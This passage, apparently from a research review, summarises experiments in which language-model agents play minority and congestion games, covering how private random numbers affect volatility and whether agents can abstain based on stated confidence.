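Giving agents different numbers helped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini but made little or no difference to Luna and Haiku. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Different numbers therefore divide a group that a shared number would push toward the same choice. Sol sent almost the same total share of requests to A whether the numbers were shared or different, so the gain came from how each group divided its requests. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not have this effect.

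Chong and colleagues gave every agent in the minority game its own random number and told the agents they could use or ignore it. With six Pro agents, volatility fell from 1.6 times the chance value to about the chance value, but the Pro agents still earned less than the others. Few choices seemed to follow the number, and this result comes from a single run.

### Can these agents abstain?

None of these experiments lets an agent sit out because it lacks a strategy with a good enough record. Staying home is safe in Ilami and Heydari's game, but in the games with symmetric payoffs it wins only if the resource is overloaded. When capacity was one in Johnson's most sophisticated population, overloads occurred in 92 percent of rounds, but agents inclined to follow their models' forecasts still won 84 percent of the time, mostly by staying away.

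Two of the experiments come closer to having agents act only when a strategy has succeeded. Ezaki and colleagues let agents wait instead of choosing a server, but waiting only postponed a job that had a deadline, and it did not depend on the agent's confidence. Mori and Johnson asked every agent to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, but do not describe using the answers. An experimenter could make agents abstain when their stated confidence is low, although stated confidence is not the same as a record of past success. Copies of one model that see the same history might also report similar confidence and so enter and leave together, as agents who share a strategy do in the minority game with abstention.
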